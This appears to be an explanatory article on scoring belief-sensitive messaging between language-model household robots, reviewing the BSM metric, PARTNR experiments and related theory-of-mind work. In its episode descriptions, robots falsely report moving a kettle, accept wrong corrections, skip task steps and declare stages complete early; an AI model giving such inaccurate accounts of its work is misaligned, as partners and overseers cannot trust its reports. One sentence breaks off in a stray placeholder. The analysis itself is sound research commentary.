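# Belief-sensitive communication between robots as a measure of functional theory of mind

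## What does it mean for a robot to use theory of mind when it speaks?

Communication is belief-sensitive when what an agent says depends on what its listener already knows or believes. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether robots that run on language models do it too.

Suppose two household robots have to make a pot of tea. A four-legged robot started in the laundry room and saw the kettle on a shelf there. The other robot, a humanoid, is in the kitchen. Only the humanoid can fill a kettle and switch it on, but it has not yet seen one. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, put pairs of language-model robots into simulated homes like this. Each robot keeps a private record of the rooms, furniture and objects it has come across. The record leaves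 out rooms the robot has not visited and the contents of closed cupboards. Each robot therefore has to act on the part of the world it has seen, a condition called partial observability.

Partial observability makes planning together much harder than planning alone. When several agents have separate views and cannot communicate, the computing time needed to find their best joint plan grows, in the worst case, as an exponential of an exponential of the problem's size. As Dongre and Hakkani-Tür point out, if the agents can tell each other everything they see, the problem reduces to that of a single planner with one combined view, which is still hard but far less so.

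Pooling everything is rarely practical, though. If each message uses up one of the four-legged robot's turns, it has to choose what to mention based on what the humanoid already believes. A humanoid that has never been in the laundry room can skip a search of the house once it hears that the kettle is on the shelf there. A humanoid that walked through the laundry room a minute ago learns nothing from the same message. A humanoid that saw the kettle on the kitchen counter before the other robot carried it away now holds a false belief, and will go to an empty counter unless somebody corrects it. In all three cases, the kettle is on the same shelf and the sender (the agent that writes the message) knows this, but the beliefs of the partner (the agent that receives the message) differ.

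Common ground is what both agents know and can assume each other to know. The term is used in the study of human conversation, especially in the work of the psychologist Herbert Clark. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür use a simpler version, in which common ground is whatever both robots have seen. This version ignores whether each robot can assume the other knows something. Two robots might each have passed the kettle on separate trips, with neither having any reason to think the other knows about it. A robot can also use common ground to describe a location, but "on the shelf above the washing machine" helps only a partner that knows where the washing machine is.

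To keep track of such things, an agent needs theory of mind, the ability to take account of what others know, believe, want or intend. Psychologists have long looked for it in children with the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, where Sally still believes the marble is. A child who says "the box" has given the marble's real location instead.

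Language models did well on this test early on, which started a long argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recounts it. Critics pointed out that the classic stories and their answers were common in the training data, and that small changes, such as giving the cupboards in a story transparent doors, sharply lowered the scores. Leading models now match people on many tests of this kind. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and found components that track a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. The same components also tracked this mismatch for out-of-date photographs, where nobody's mind is involved.

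A model that answers a question about Sally is responding to an examiner, however it arrives at the answer. Nobody questions the robot in the laundry room, so it has to notice for itself that the humanoid lacks a fact, and then act on it.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turned this difference into two definitions. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict correctly, when asked, what another agent will do or believe. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's behaviour to a particular partner during an interaction. We rarely separate the two in people, because we expect someone who can tell us that an opponent always plays Rock to start playing Paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of a language model, but that most benchmarks rely on this assumption because they measure only predictions.

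Take an agent that interacts with a partner for *n* rounds. Write a₁, …, aₙ for what the partner actually does and â₁, …, âₙ for what the agent predicts. The literal loss, in slightly simplified notation, is

L = D( φ(a₁, …, aₙ), φ(â₁, …, âₙ) )

Here φ picks out the aspect of behaviour that matters. It can leave the actions as they are or translate them into something more abstract, such as intentions or beliefs. D is any measure of distance between the actual behaviour and the prediction. In the experiments below, φ leaves the actions as they are and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

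For the functional measure, write rₜ for the reward that the agent earns in round *t*, and bₜ for the reward that the best possible policy against this same partner would have earned in that round. The functional regret is the total shortfall:

Δ = (b₁ − r₁) + (b₂ − r₂) + … + (bₙ − rₙ)

A regret of zero means that no agent could have done better with this partner. The formula doesn't include the agent's predictions, so an agent can in principle do well without making any. Riemer and colleagues accept that functional theory of mind, as they define it, doesn't require an explicit inner model of the partner.

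They also compute a third number that connects the other two, which is the regret the agent would have had if it had played the best reply to each of its own predictions. If that number is low and the actual regret is high, the agent had the information but failed to use it.

Low regret is uninformative when one policy suits every partner, because an agent can then score perfectly while ignoring who its partner is. Riemer and colleagues therefore propose checking the task by taking the best response to one partner, playing it against a partner drawn at random from the same pool, and measuring how much it loses on average. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a win might earn a point and a loss cost one. If each partner always plays the same action, and the three actions are equally common in the pool, the borrowed response wins, ties and loses a third of the time each, for regrets of 0, 1 and 2. The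 average regret is 1 point per round, the same as for random play, so the game is a good test of whether an agent adapts to its partner.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) draws a similar-sounding but different distinction, between questions that ask for a character's mental state and questions that ask what follows from it, such as how the character will behave. Both kinds are questions about a story, so by the definitions above, a model that answers either kind well has shown only literal theory of mind.

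### The Rock, Paper, Scissors experiment

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move. The prompt contained the rules and the history of play. The researchers asked for the model's own move in one query and its prediction of the opponent's move in another.

LLAMA-2 70B Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 92.1% of the time, but it scored 0.857 points per round below the optimum. The 95% confidence interval extends to 0.999, so its play was barely distinguishable from picking moves at random. If it had followed its own predictions, it would have scored 0.119 points below the optimum. This shortfall comes from the 7.9% of predictions that were wrong, since acting on a wrong prediction leads either to a tie, which is one point below the optimum, or to a defeat, which is two points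 below.

| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round, as played | Points lost per round, had it followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| LLAMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

The tabular learner is a small program that keeps a running table of which moves have worked well. Although it starts without the payoff rules, it lost about a tenth as much as LLAMA-2.

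Someone might defend the language models on the ground that random play is the safe choice. It is the game's Nash equilibrium, the strategy that no opponent can exploit. Riemer and colleagues reply that safety of this kind is for worst-case opponents, and that deployed models mostly meet people and imperfect agents. Another of their experiments seems to me_placeholder

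## How is belief-sensitive messaging scored?

Belief-sensitive messaging (BSM), the metric that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür introduced in May 2026, scores a robot's messages without using rewards. This avoids a problem with regret, which is easy to compute in Rock, Paper, Scissors because every move has a known best reply, whereas nobody knows the best message for a robot to send while it is making tea. The BSM score depends only on which things a robot names in its messages and on what it and its partner have each seen by then. Computing it requires a full record of what each robot has seen at each moment, which a simulator can supply.

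### The household test bed

The houses and tasks come from *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at Meta. It has 100,000 tasks set in 60 furnished houses in the 3D simulator Habitat. Each task is an instruction in plain English. Some instructions, such as taking all the dirty plates to the sink, let the two agents divide the work as they like. Some specify where things must stand relative to each other, or the order in which the agents must do things. Others include a step that only one of the agents can do, such as washing the dishes.

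Each task has a short program that checks the state of the house as the agents work. For example, if the task is to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves, the program checks whether the toys were next to each other, whether they reached the shelves, and whether this happened in the right order. Percent complete is the share of these conditions that the agents met. An episode (one attempt at one task) succeeds only if the agents met all of them.

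Chang and colleagues designed PARTNR for a robot and a person, and in their automated tests a second language model played the person. The two models could not send each other messages. They took 3,295 simulator steps on average, while one model working alone took 2,519. Pairs of people were faster than one person, taking 2,370 steps compared with 3,047. Chang and colleagues attribute the models' slowness to poor tracking of what the partner was doing. About 21% of the paired models' actions did not advance the task, compared with 5% for the lone model.

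A text channel is an obvious thing to try here, and Dongre and Hakkani-Tür added one. (Their version is separate from PARTNR-Dialog, an extension with a "Talk" action that Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026) introduced in *LLawCo* a month later.)

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also made each robot's knowledge private. In the original benchmark's partially observed setting, both robots' cameras fed a shared record of where things were, so nothing one robot saw was news to the other. The record contained every room and piece of furniture from the start and lacked only the movable objects. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür instead gave each robot its own world graph, a tree that runs from the house to its rooms, from each room to its furniture, and from each piece of furniture to the objects on or in it. The robots start in different rooms, and neither can read the other's graph.

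The quadruped is a simulated version of Boston Dynamics' Spot. Both robots can move around, search rooms, open and close furniture, and carry things. Only the humanoid can clean, fill and pour, or switch things on and off. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that neither robot can solve the tasks alone. That seems too strong, since the humanoid can do everything the quadruped can. The quadruped needs the humanoid for some steps, while the humanoid mainly gains information and time from the quadruped's help. The simulator handles every movement, so failures come from planning and communication rather than motor control.

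A robot chooses its next action whenever it finishes the last one, notices a change or receives a message. The prompt to its language model contains the task, the robot's own world graph written out as text, a list of possible actions, and the robot's past thoughts and actions. The model writes a thought and then an action. The prompt doesn't list what the partner has seen, so the robot has to infer that from the partner's messages and its own observations.

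Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tried two versions of the text channel. In the costed channel, sending a message is one of the listed actions, so a robot that sends one cannot move or lift anything that turn. Reading messages does not use a turn. In the free channel, the model can attach a message to a physical action without using an extra turn, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. If messages did harm only by using up turns, the harm should disappear in the free channel.

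With either channel, the prompt can tell the robots to write only when necessary or encourage them to write often. It also asks them to begin each message with a label for its purpose: PLAN, STATUS, CONFIRM, BLOCKED or CORRECT.

An episode ends when the robots stop or reach the step limit. The paper sets this limit at 10,000 simulator steps. The conference poster by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür gives 2,000, which is hard to reconcile with a published episode that ran for 6,869 steps.

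### Observation sets, belief sets and mentions

A robot's observation set contains everything it has itself seen so far, including rooms and furniture as well as objects. Write Vₛ for the sender's observation set and Vₚ for the partner's. The belief set B adds whatever the other robot has mentioned:

B = V ∪ (all things named in the messages the robot has received)

The symbol ∪ joins two sets. If nobody sends messages, a robot's belief set and observation set are the same. Both sets can grow but never shrink, and they record things without their locations. If a humanoid sees the kettle on the counter and somebody then moves it, the kettle stays in the humanoid's observation set, but that set does not include the humanoid's false belief about where the kettle is now.

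The mention set M of a message contains the rooms, furniture and objects that the message names. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür find them with a program that searches the text for the simulator's exact names, such as toy_pineapple_0 or counter_68, so "the lamp" doesn't count as a mention. Because M is a set, naming the same thing twice in one message counts as one mention. A message without any mentions, such as a promise to wait, gets no score.

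Each mention belongs to one of four classes:

| Has the sender seen it? | Has the partner seen it? | What the mention is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Common ground | The kitchen counter, after both robots have been in the kitchen |
| Yes | No | Partner-novel | The kettle that only the sender has found |
| No | Yes | Known only to the partner | A cup that the sender has only heard about from its partner |
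| No | No | Ungrounded | A teapot that the sender expects to find somewhere |

An ungrounded mention may refer to something the language model made up or to a real thing the robots have yet to find, such as an object the task instruction calls for. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür count both in the same class.

In one published episode of the pineapple task, the quadruped wrote that it had put the pineapple on a kitchen counter and asked the humanoid to put the toy food next to it. The message mentioned the two toys, the counter and the kitchen, and the program classed two of these four mentions as partner-novel and two as ungrounded. Three simulator steps later, the quadruped wrote that the toys were now side by side. This message mentioned the toys and the counter again but not the kitchen, and the program classed two mentions as partner-novel and one as ungrounded.

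If the robots' records did not change in those three steps, the kitchen must have been one of the two ungrounded mentions in the first message. That is odd, because the quadruped had just put a toy there. The program uses the last copy of each world graph saved before the message, so an out-of-date copy may be the reason.

### From mentions to a score

The simplest thing to measure is the share of mentions that are partner-novel. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür call this information novelty (IN). Write D for the set of all things that the sender has seen and the partner has not. Then

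IN = |M ∩ D| / |M|

Here ∩ means the elements two sets share, and the vertical bars mean the number of elements in a set. The quadruped's messages about the pineapple have information novelty scores of 2/4 = 0.50 and 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

Information novelty alone is weak evidence of whether a sender fits its messages to its partner. At the start of an episode, the robots are in different rooms, and most of what the sender has seen may be new to the partner. A robot that named things from its own graph at random would then score high. Later, when both robots have walked through most of the house, the same robot would score low, even though it would still be choosing what to mention without considering what its partner knows.

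To correct for this, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür subtract a base rate, which is the share of everything the sender has seen that is partner-novel:

BSM = |M ∩ D| / |M| − |D| / |Vₛ|

For a single message, BSM is therefore information novelty minus the base rate. Ecologists measure a predator's preference for one kind of prey in much the same way, as that prey's share of the predator's diet minus its share of the available food.

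The base rate depends on what the researcher includes in the observation sets. Rooms and furniture count, so if both robots know the same forty pieces of furniture from the start, a few newly found objects make up only a small share of the total. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe the robots' starting graphs as having nothing in common, but they formally define the static room layout as common to both.

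### An example with ten objects

Suppose the sender knows ten objects and the partner has seen six of them. This example leaves out rooms and furniture to keep the numbers small. The four objects the partner has not seen are partner-novel, so the base rate is 4/10 = 0.40. If the sender's message names two objects the partner has not seen and one that it has, two thirds of the mentions are partner-novel, and the score is 0.67 − 0.40 = +0.27.

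Other messages in the same situation would score as follows:

| What the message names | Share that is partner-novel | BSM |
|---|---|---|
| Three new objects | 1.00 | +0.60 |
| Two new objects and one the partner has seen | 0.67 | +0.27 |
| Two new objects and three the partner has seen | 0.40 | 0 |
| All ten objects | 0.40 | 0 |
| One new object and two the partner has seen | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| Two new objects, one the partner has seen, and four that neither robot has seen | 0.29 | −0.11 |
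| Three objects the partner has seen | 0 | −0.40 |

("New" here means partner-novel.)

A message scores zero when the proportion of objects new to the partner is the same in the message as among all the objects the sender knows. For example, a message that lists all ten objects scores zero even though it tells the partner about every object the partner was missing, because BSM measures how selective the sender is.

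A sender that picks objects at random also scores zero on average. But of the 120 ways to choose three objects out of ten, 40 include at least two of the four new ones, so this sender would score +0.27 or better on a third of its three-object messages. One high-scoring message is weak evidence, so the score is only useful over many messages. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report it for all the messages in a test condition together and for each of the five labels separately. Their formula doesn't specify whether to pool all the mentions first or to score each message and average the scores.

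With a base rate of *b*, a message can score anywhere from −*b* to 1 − *b*, so the possible scores in this situation range from −0.40 to +0.60. Suppose the same sender had written earlier, when its partner had seen only one of the ten objects. The base rate would have been 0.90, and a message that named two new objects and the familiar one would have scored 0.67 − 0.90 = −0.23. A random choice would usually have scored higher, because nine of the ten objects were new to the partner.

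The same message can also score lower when the sender repeats it. Suppose the partner looks at the two new objects mentioned in the +0.27 message, and the sender then sends that message again. Only two of the ten objects are still new to the partner, so the base rate drops to 0.20. None of the three mentions is partner-novel any more, so the repeated message scores −0.20.

However, if the partner has read the first message but has not yet gone to look, the repeat scores +0.27 again, because the formula uses the partner's observation set and not its belief set. Information novelty, as Dongre and Hakkani-Tür define it, has the same limitation as BSM. They say it shows whether messages pass on new observations or repeat what the partner has already heard, but it cannot distinguish the two until the partner has made the observation itself.

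When the partner replies, the roles swap. If the partner has seen only the six objects, it knows nothing that the other robot doesn't. Its base rate is therefore 0, and everything it writes scores 0 because none of its mentions can be partner-novel.

### Measuring whether the robots' knowledge converges

BSM and information novelty describe messages. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also measure how far the two robots' knowledge of the house overlaps, first in what they have seen and then in what they have either seen or heard about:

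Observation convergence (OC) = |Vₛ ∩ Vₚ| / |Vₛ ∪ Vₚ|

Belief convergence (BC) = |Bₛ ∩ Bₚ| / |Bₛ ∪ Bₚ|

Alignment gap = BC − OC

Each of the two convergence measures compares two sets by dividing the number of items they share by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The result is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical.

If the partner in the ten-object example has seen only its six objects and the robots have not yet exchanged messages, observation convergence is 6/10 = 0.60. The sender then writes the message with two new objects and one familiar one. The partner's belief set grows to eight objects, all of which the sender also knows, so belief convergence is 8/10 = 0.80. Observation convergence stays at 0.60 because the partner has only heard about the two new objects, so the alignment gap is +0.20.

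A useful message may keep observation convergence low. Once the humanoid learns that the kettle is in the laundry room, it has no reason to search the bedrooms, and it may never see things there that the quadruped has seen. For two silent robots, the alignment gap is always zero because their belief sets are the same as their observation sets. A positive gap therefore shows that messages added to the overlap within an episode, but not that the robots ended up with more in common than a silent pair would have, since the silent pair might have explored more of the house together.

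Ungrounded mentions can make the alignment gap negative. If the sender's message also names four objects that neither robot has seen, all four enter the partner's belief set, which then contains twelve objects. The sender's belief set still contains ten, because a robot's own messages don't add to its beliefs. The two sets share eight of fourteen distinct objects, so belief convergence is 0.57 and the alignment gap is −0.03. By this measure, the message made the robots' beliefs slightly less aligned, even though it told the partner about two real objects.

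Dongre and Hakkani-Tür therefore compute the alignment gap a second time without the ungrounded mentions. In the example, this brings the gap back to +0.20. The difference between the two versions, 0.23 here, is how much the ungrounded mentions lowered the gap.

### What a positive or negative score means

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür interpret a positive BSM score as targeted information transfer, meaning that the sender prefers to mention things its partner does not know about. They interpret a negative score as a preference for common ground, which they see as reflecting "grounding or coordination behavior rather than a lack of partner modeling". Grounding is what speakers do to make sure they understand each other.

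Sensible messages can easily have negative scores. Suppose both robots have seen the kettle, the counter and the sink, and the quadruped writes that it will bring the kettle to the counter if the humanoid will then fill it at the sink. If these are three of the six familiar objects in the example, the message scores −0.40, the lowest possible score. The humanoid has still learned who is going to do what, which it needed to know. BSM doesn't count this information because it is about the quadruped's intentions, and BSM covers only the things that a message names.

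This is why the labels are useful. When a robot labels a message PLAN, it is often dividing up work that involves familiar objects, so a negative score is unsurprising. A STATUS message reports what the robot has found or done, so its score should ideally be higher.

Ungrounded mentions, like common ground, can make a score negative. In the table above, the message that scores −0.11 names just one familiar object, and it would have scored +0.27 without its four ungrounded mentions. Ungrounded mentions count toward the total number of mentions but can never be partner-novel, so they always lower the first term of the formula. They don't affect the base rate, which covers only things the sender has seen. A negative score might therefore come from a robot that is coordinating well over shared objects or from one that is naming objects it has never seen.

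Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe BSM as a behavioural probe of functional theory of mind because it concerns whether robots adapt their messages to what their partner currently knows. Like the functional regret of Riemer and colleagues, it requires no predictions from the agent. Unlike regret, BSM does not depend on whether a message helps. In the ten-object example, a robot could score +0.60 by telling its partner about a vase, a cushion and a candle, even if their task is to make tea and they need none of these objects.

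## What did language-model robots score in household tasks?

In the May 2026 experiment, robots running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had an overall BSM score of −0.085 when each message used up a turn and −0.232 when it did not. Both scores are below zero, which means the robots mentioned things that were new to their partner less often than if they had picked at random from everything they had seen. They also finished fewer tasks than pairs of robots that could not talk.

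### The conditions

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür picked 100 PARTNR tasks before running any of them. The tasks covered four kinds: plain rearrangement, placing objects in a certain spatial relation, doing things in a certain order, and changing an object's state, for example by cleaning it. Sonnet attempted the tasks in five conditions. One had no text channel. The other four combined either the costed or the free channel with a prompt that either told the robots to write sparingly or encouraged them to write. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and Mistral Large received only the sparing prompt, and their published figures compare only the costed channel with no channel.

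In 20 of the 100 tasks, at least one talking pair never reached an end point. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür removed these tasks from every condition, leaving 80. A pair that never finished presumably got stuck, so removing these tasks probably makes talking look a little better than it was.

### Scores by type of message

On the costed channel, PLAN messages scored −0.155 and pulled the overall score down. BLOCKED messages, in which a robot reports an obstacle, scored −0.065. STATUS messages scored +0.001, and CONFIRM and CORRECT messages were also within 0.01 of zero. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say the robots passed on information mainly through status reports. That is generous, since a random choice would also get the STATUS score, although ungrounded mentions lowered it.

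The researchers attribute the low score for plans to a preference for common ground. But ungrounded mentions also lower the score, and the robots made three times as many of them as mentions of common ground. Without separate counts for each label, it is hard to know which of the two made the plans score so low.

With the free channel, the score for status reports fell from +0.001 to −0.194. The score for CONFIRM messages fell to −0.252, and the score for CORRECT messages fell to −0.118. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür found in the transcripts that robots repeatedly sent nearly the same status report. Robots mostly didn't do this on the costed channel, where a repeat uses up a turn. As in the ten-object example, a repeated message usually scores below zero once the partner has seen what it names. A robot that makes one useful report and then repeats it ten times will therefore tend to have a negative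 average.

This explanation is plausible, but Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't say how many of the messages were repeats. The channels may also have differed in their prompts. They describe running the free channel first with the sparing prompt, but in the caption to their results they call that same condition "structurally-encouraged". If the caption is right, the prompt may have caused some of the extra messages.

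The program that finds mentions also did much worse on the free channel, where robots tended to write "the lamp" instead of the simulator's exact name. In a sample of 60 messages, it found 73% of the references on the costed channel and only 15% on the free one. The −0.232 is therefore based on a small and possibly unusual part of what the robots discussed.

### What the robots mentioned

About two thirds of the mentions were of things that neither robot had seen:

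| Class of mention | Costed channel | Free channel |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | 110 (22%) | 95 (25%) |
| Partner-novel | 59 (12%) | 31 (8%) |
| Known only to the partner | 5 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
| Ungrounded | 337 (66%) | 245 (65%) |
| Total | 511 | 375 |

The ungrounded share ranged from 60% to 69% across all the talking conditions. The robots sent about three and a half times as many messages on the free channel, yet it has the lower total, presumably because the program missed so many references there. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also had another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for references in the 60-message sample, including those in ordinary prose. It classed 168 of 206 references (82%) as ungrounded.

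The published counts don't separate invented objects from ones the task requires but neither robot has found yet, so it's hard to judge how worrying the 66% is.

The ungrounded mentions also made the alignment gap negative in every talking condition. On the costed channel with the sparing prompt, observation convergence at the end of an episode was 0.67 and belief convergence was 0.51, a gap of −0.15 (figures are rounded). The gap was positive early in the episodes and fell as the belief sets accumulated things that neither robot had seen. Without the ungrounded mentions, the final gap was +0.19. On the free channel, the final gap was −0.05, or +0.06 without the ungrounded mentions.

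Some of this is an artefact of how the formula counts beliefs. Both robots read the task instruction, so when one names a lamp they have to move, the partner learns nothing false and no disagreement arises. The formula still counts the lamp as something only the partner believes in.

Even with the corrected figures, the robots that talked ended up with less in common than the silent ones. Silent pairs ended with an observation convergence of 0.92, meaning that the two robots had seen almost exactly the same things. Adding the corrected gap of 0.19 to the costed channel's 0.67 gives 0.86, and the other talking conditions also stay below 0.92.

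### Fewer clashes and fewer finished tasks

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measure conflict by taking the moments when both robots choose an action at the same time, and counting how often they choose the same action on the same target. These are the results for Sonnet:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average percent complete | Identical simultaneous actions | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
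| No channel | 70.6% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Costed, sparing | 52.9% | 71.6% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Costed, encouraged | 47.1% | 61.5% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Free | 41.2% | 52.0% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free, encouraged | 39.2% | 41.0% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Fewer than four messages per episode were enough to nearly eliminate identical actions. Silent robots made the same choice 94% of the time when they chose at the same time, as might be expected since both ran on the same model and had the same instruction. Surprisingly, they still completed more tasks than any pair that could talk. The 94% figure excludes moments when only one robot was choosing, so the silent pairs may have divided the work better than it suggests.

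On the costed channel with the sparing prompt, success fell by almost 18 percentage points, while average percent complete fell by only 4. Judging by the table, failed episodes in this condition were about 40% complete on average, compared with about 17% for silent pairs, so many of the talking pairs got some way into a task but didn't finish it. On the free channel with the encouraging prompt, failed episodes were only about 3% complete, so most of the pairs that failed had made almost no progress.

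The other two models also did worse with the costed channel than without it. Haiku's success rate fell by 36.8 points and Mistral Large's by 5.0, while their rates of identical actions fell by 60 and 41 points, respectively.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. A success rate of 70.6% on 80 tasks would mean 56.5 successes. All five of Sonnet's rates match whole numbers out of 51 (36, 27, 24, 21 and 20), so there may have been only 51 episodes. The latest version of the paper still gives 80, and the conference poster by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür repeats the same rates. The paper's comparison of the three models also shows Sonnet's success rate falling by 10.0 points and its percent complete by 21.8, which contradicts the paper's main results. The poster shows drops of 17.7 and 3.9 points, which match the main results.

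The significance test has a similar problem. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report *p* < 0.01 for the fall in success across the models, using a Wilcoxon test on paired episodes. For Mistral Large, a fall of 5 points on 80 tasks is a net loss of four tasks. Even if no task had gone the other way, the two-sided *p* would be 0.125, the probability that a fair coin lands on the same side four times in a row, so the loss could easily be chance. Haiku's loss is far too big for that, and Sonnet did worse in all four of its talking conditions than when silent. The direction of the result therefore seems fairly reliable for those two models, though its exact size is less certain.

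### Two episodes

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür publish one episode in which dialogue works as it should. In episode 771, the pineapple task on the costed channel, the quadruped asked the humanoid for help and told it where the pineapple was and what to do next. It later reported that the toys were side by side, which mattered because the instruction required this step before the move to the shelves. Even so, three of the seven mentions in the two messages were ungrounded.

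In episode 315, the robots had to bring an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, one after another, and then put them all on a chair in the dining room. The pair talking on the free channel met none of the task's conditions, while a silent pair met 83% of them.

At the first step, the quadruped announced that the kettle was in the entryway, although it had not moved one. At the same step, the humanoid correctly wrote that it had not found a kettle in the kitchen. A step later, the humanoid agreed that the kettle was done, while the quadruped wrote that it could not move the kettle because it didn't know its exact name or location. The humanoid then wrongly corrected the quadruped, which accepted the correction. Each robot had evidence against the claim that the kettle had been moved, but disregarded it when the other sounded sure.

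By step 8, both robots reported searching for the lamp without finding it. The time stamps count simulator steps, and an episode normally takes thousands of them, so neither can have searched much of the house by then. They agreed to skip the lamp, then the backpack, and went straight to the last part of the task. Hundreds of steps later, the humanoid reported fetching the kettle from the entryway and placing it on a dining room chair. The pair sent 34 messages in all.

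According to Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, the simulator never contained an electric kettle during the episode. That is hard to reconcile with the silent pair's score of 83%, since the kettle was one of only three objects that had to be moved. Either way, the robots spent the episode on moving the kettle, and it was never moved.

BSM hardly registers this failure, because the robots mostly wrote "electric kettle" and "lamp" instead of the simulator's exact names.

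In a shorter version of the same failure on the costed channel, one robot reports that a stage of the task is complete, its partner confirms it, and both stop with work left to do. Silent pairs kept going and finished the same tasks. Stopping early fits the many half-complete failures on the costed channel.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that the content of the messages is the bottleneck, especially the ungrounded references. The transcripts make this believable, but the researchers didn't count how many failures followed this pattern or test a channel that blocked ungrounded messages. The talking robots also had extra instructions to follow and, on the free channel, a different output format, either of which could have hurt their planning.

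### Newer models

These models are old as of December 2026. Before the paper came out, Anthropic had already retired two of them from its own platforms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 28, 2025, and Claude 3.5 Haiku on February 19, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page. The robots were also simulated, and their motor skills never failed. A physical robot drops things and misjudges distances, so it would have more to report, and its partner would have more reason to doubt a report of success.

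Nobody seems to have published BSM scores for newer models. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a rerun. It tested four models on 1,000 PARTNR tasks and gave each robot a private view of the house, as Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had, but the robots could not send messages. Pairs completed 80.4% of the tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 82.3% with DeepSeek V3.2. The tasks and settings differed from those in the May experiment, so the gap to Sonnet's 70.6% is only a rough sign of progress.

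In another condition, the simulator copied everything each robot knew about objects to its partner whenever the two were in the same room. This is roughly equivalent to perfect messages about objects, with nothing made up and no turns used to send them. Episodes became 25% shorter with Gemini and 23% shorter with DeepSeek, but success changed by less than a point. Good information about objects mostly saves time on these tasks, so a robot with an excellent BSM score should finish sooner than a silent one but might not complete many more tasks.

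The same error-free information hurt the weakest of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B. Its success rate fell from 60.9% to 54.3%, and its episodes became longer. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell which changes in its record were due to its partner, because nothing marked where the new information came from. They ran each condition only once, but the drop is several times the standard error they report for a single success rate, about 1.5 points. Some of the harm in the May experiment may likewise have come from models that could not use true messages, as well as from false messages.

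Outside PARTNR, models newer than those of 2024 still send more messages than is useful, including repeated status reports. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long cooperative tasks, GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages of the four main models, 44.1 per task, and came third with a success rate of 36.0%. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 agents wrote code together. In one run, a Claude agent sent the same message 13 rounds in a row.

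Training may help. Zhou and colleagues had models study their own failed episodes in PARTNR-Dialog and derive rules from them, such as "Talk when necessary". They then fine-tuned the models on successful episodes that followed the rules. Success rates were 4.5% higher on average than those of the best existing system of talking agents. This comparison does not show whether the trained robots would also beat silent ones.

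## Which design choices change the score?

Computing a BSM score requires deciding which mentions to count, what the partner is assumed to know, and how to average over messages. Several of these decisions can turn a negative score positive even if the robots' messages stay the same. It is unclear how one of them was made in the May 2026 experiment, and the main result depends on it.

### Mentions of things nobody has seen

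In the published formula, ungrounded mentions (mentions of something the sender has not seen) lower the first term but don't affect the base rate. A researcher could leave them out to make the two terms comparable.

On the costed channel, 59 of the 511 mentions were partner-novel, a share of 0.115. Counting only the 169 mentions of things the sender had seen raises the share to 0.349. The mention counts and published scores allow a rough recalculation, assuming that both cover the same messages and that the overall score is the pooled share of partner-novel mentions minus an average base rate weighted in the same way.

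| | Costed channel | Free channel |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | −0.085 | −0.232 |
| Partner-novel share of all mentions | 0.115 | 0.083 |
| Partner-novel share of mentions of things the sender had seen | 0.349 | 0.246 |
| **If the published score counts all mentions** | | |
| Implied base rate | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Score without mentions of things the sender had not seen | +0.15 | −0.07 |
| **If the published score already leaves those mentions out** | | |
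| Implied base rate | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Score with all mentions | −0.32 | −0.40 |

When robots on the costed channel mentioned something they had seen, they may therefore have favoured things that were new to their partner (+0.15) or things their partner already knew (−0.085). On the free channel, they favoured things their partner already knew either way, though by very different amounts.

The formula suggests that the score counts all mentions, but the appendix to the same paper suggests that it excludes ungrounded ones. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür argue there that another method of finding mentions would leave BSM unchanged, because it gives the same ratio of partner-novel mentions to common ground. That follows only if ungrounded mentions don't count.

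The published overlap figures offer a rough check. If both robots have seen equally many things, the base rate can be worked out from the observation convergence (OC):

base rate = (1 − OC) / (1 + OC)

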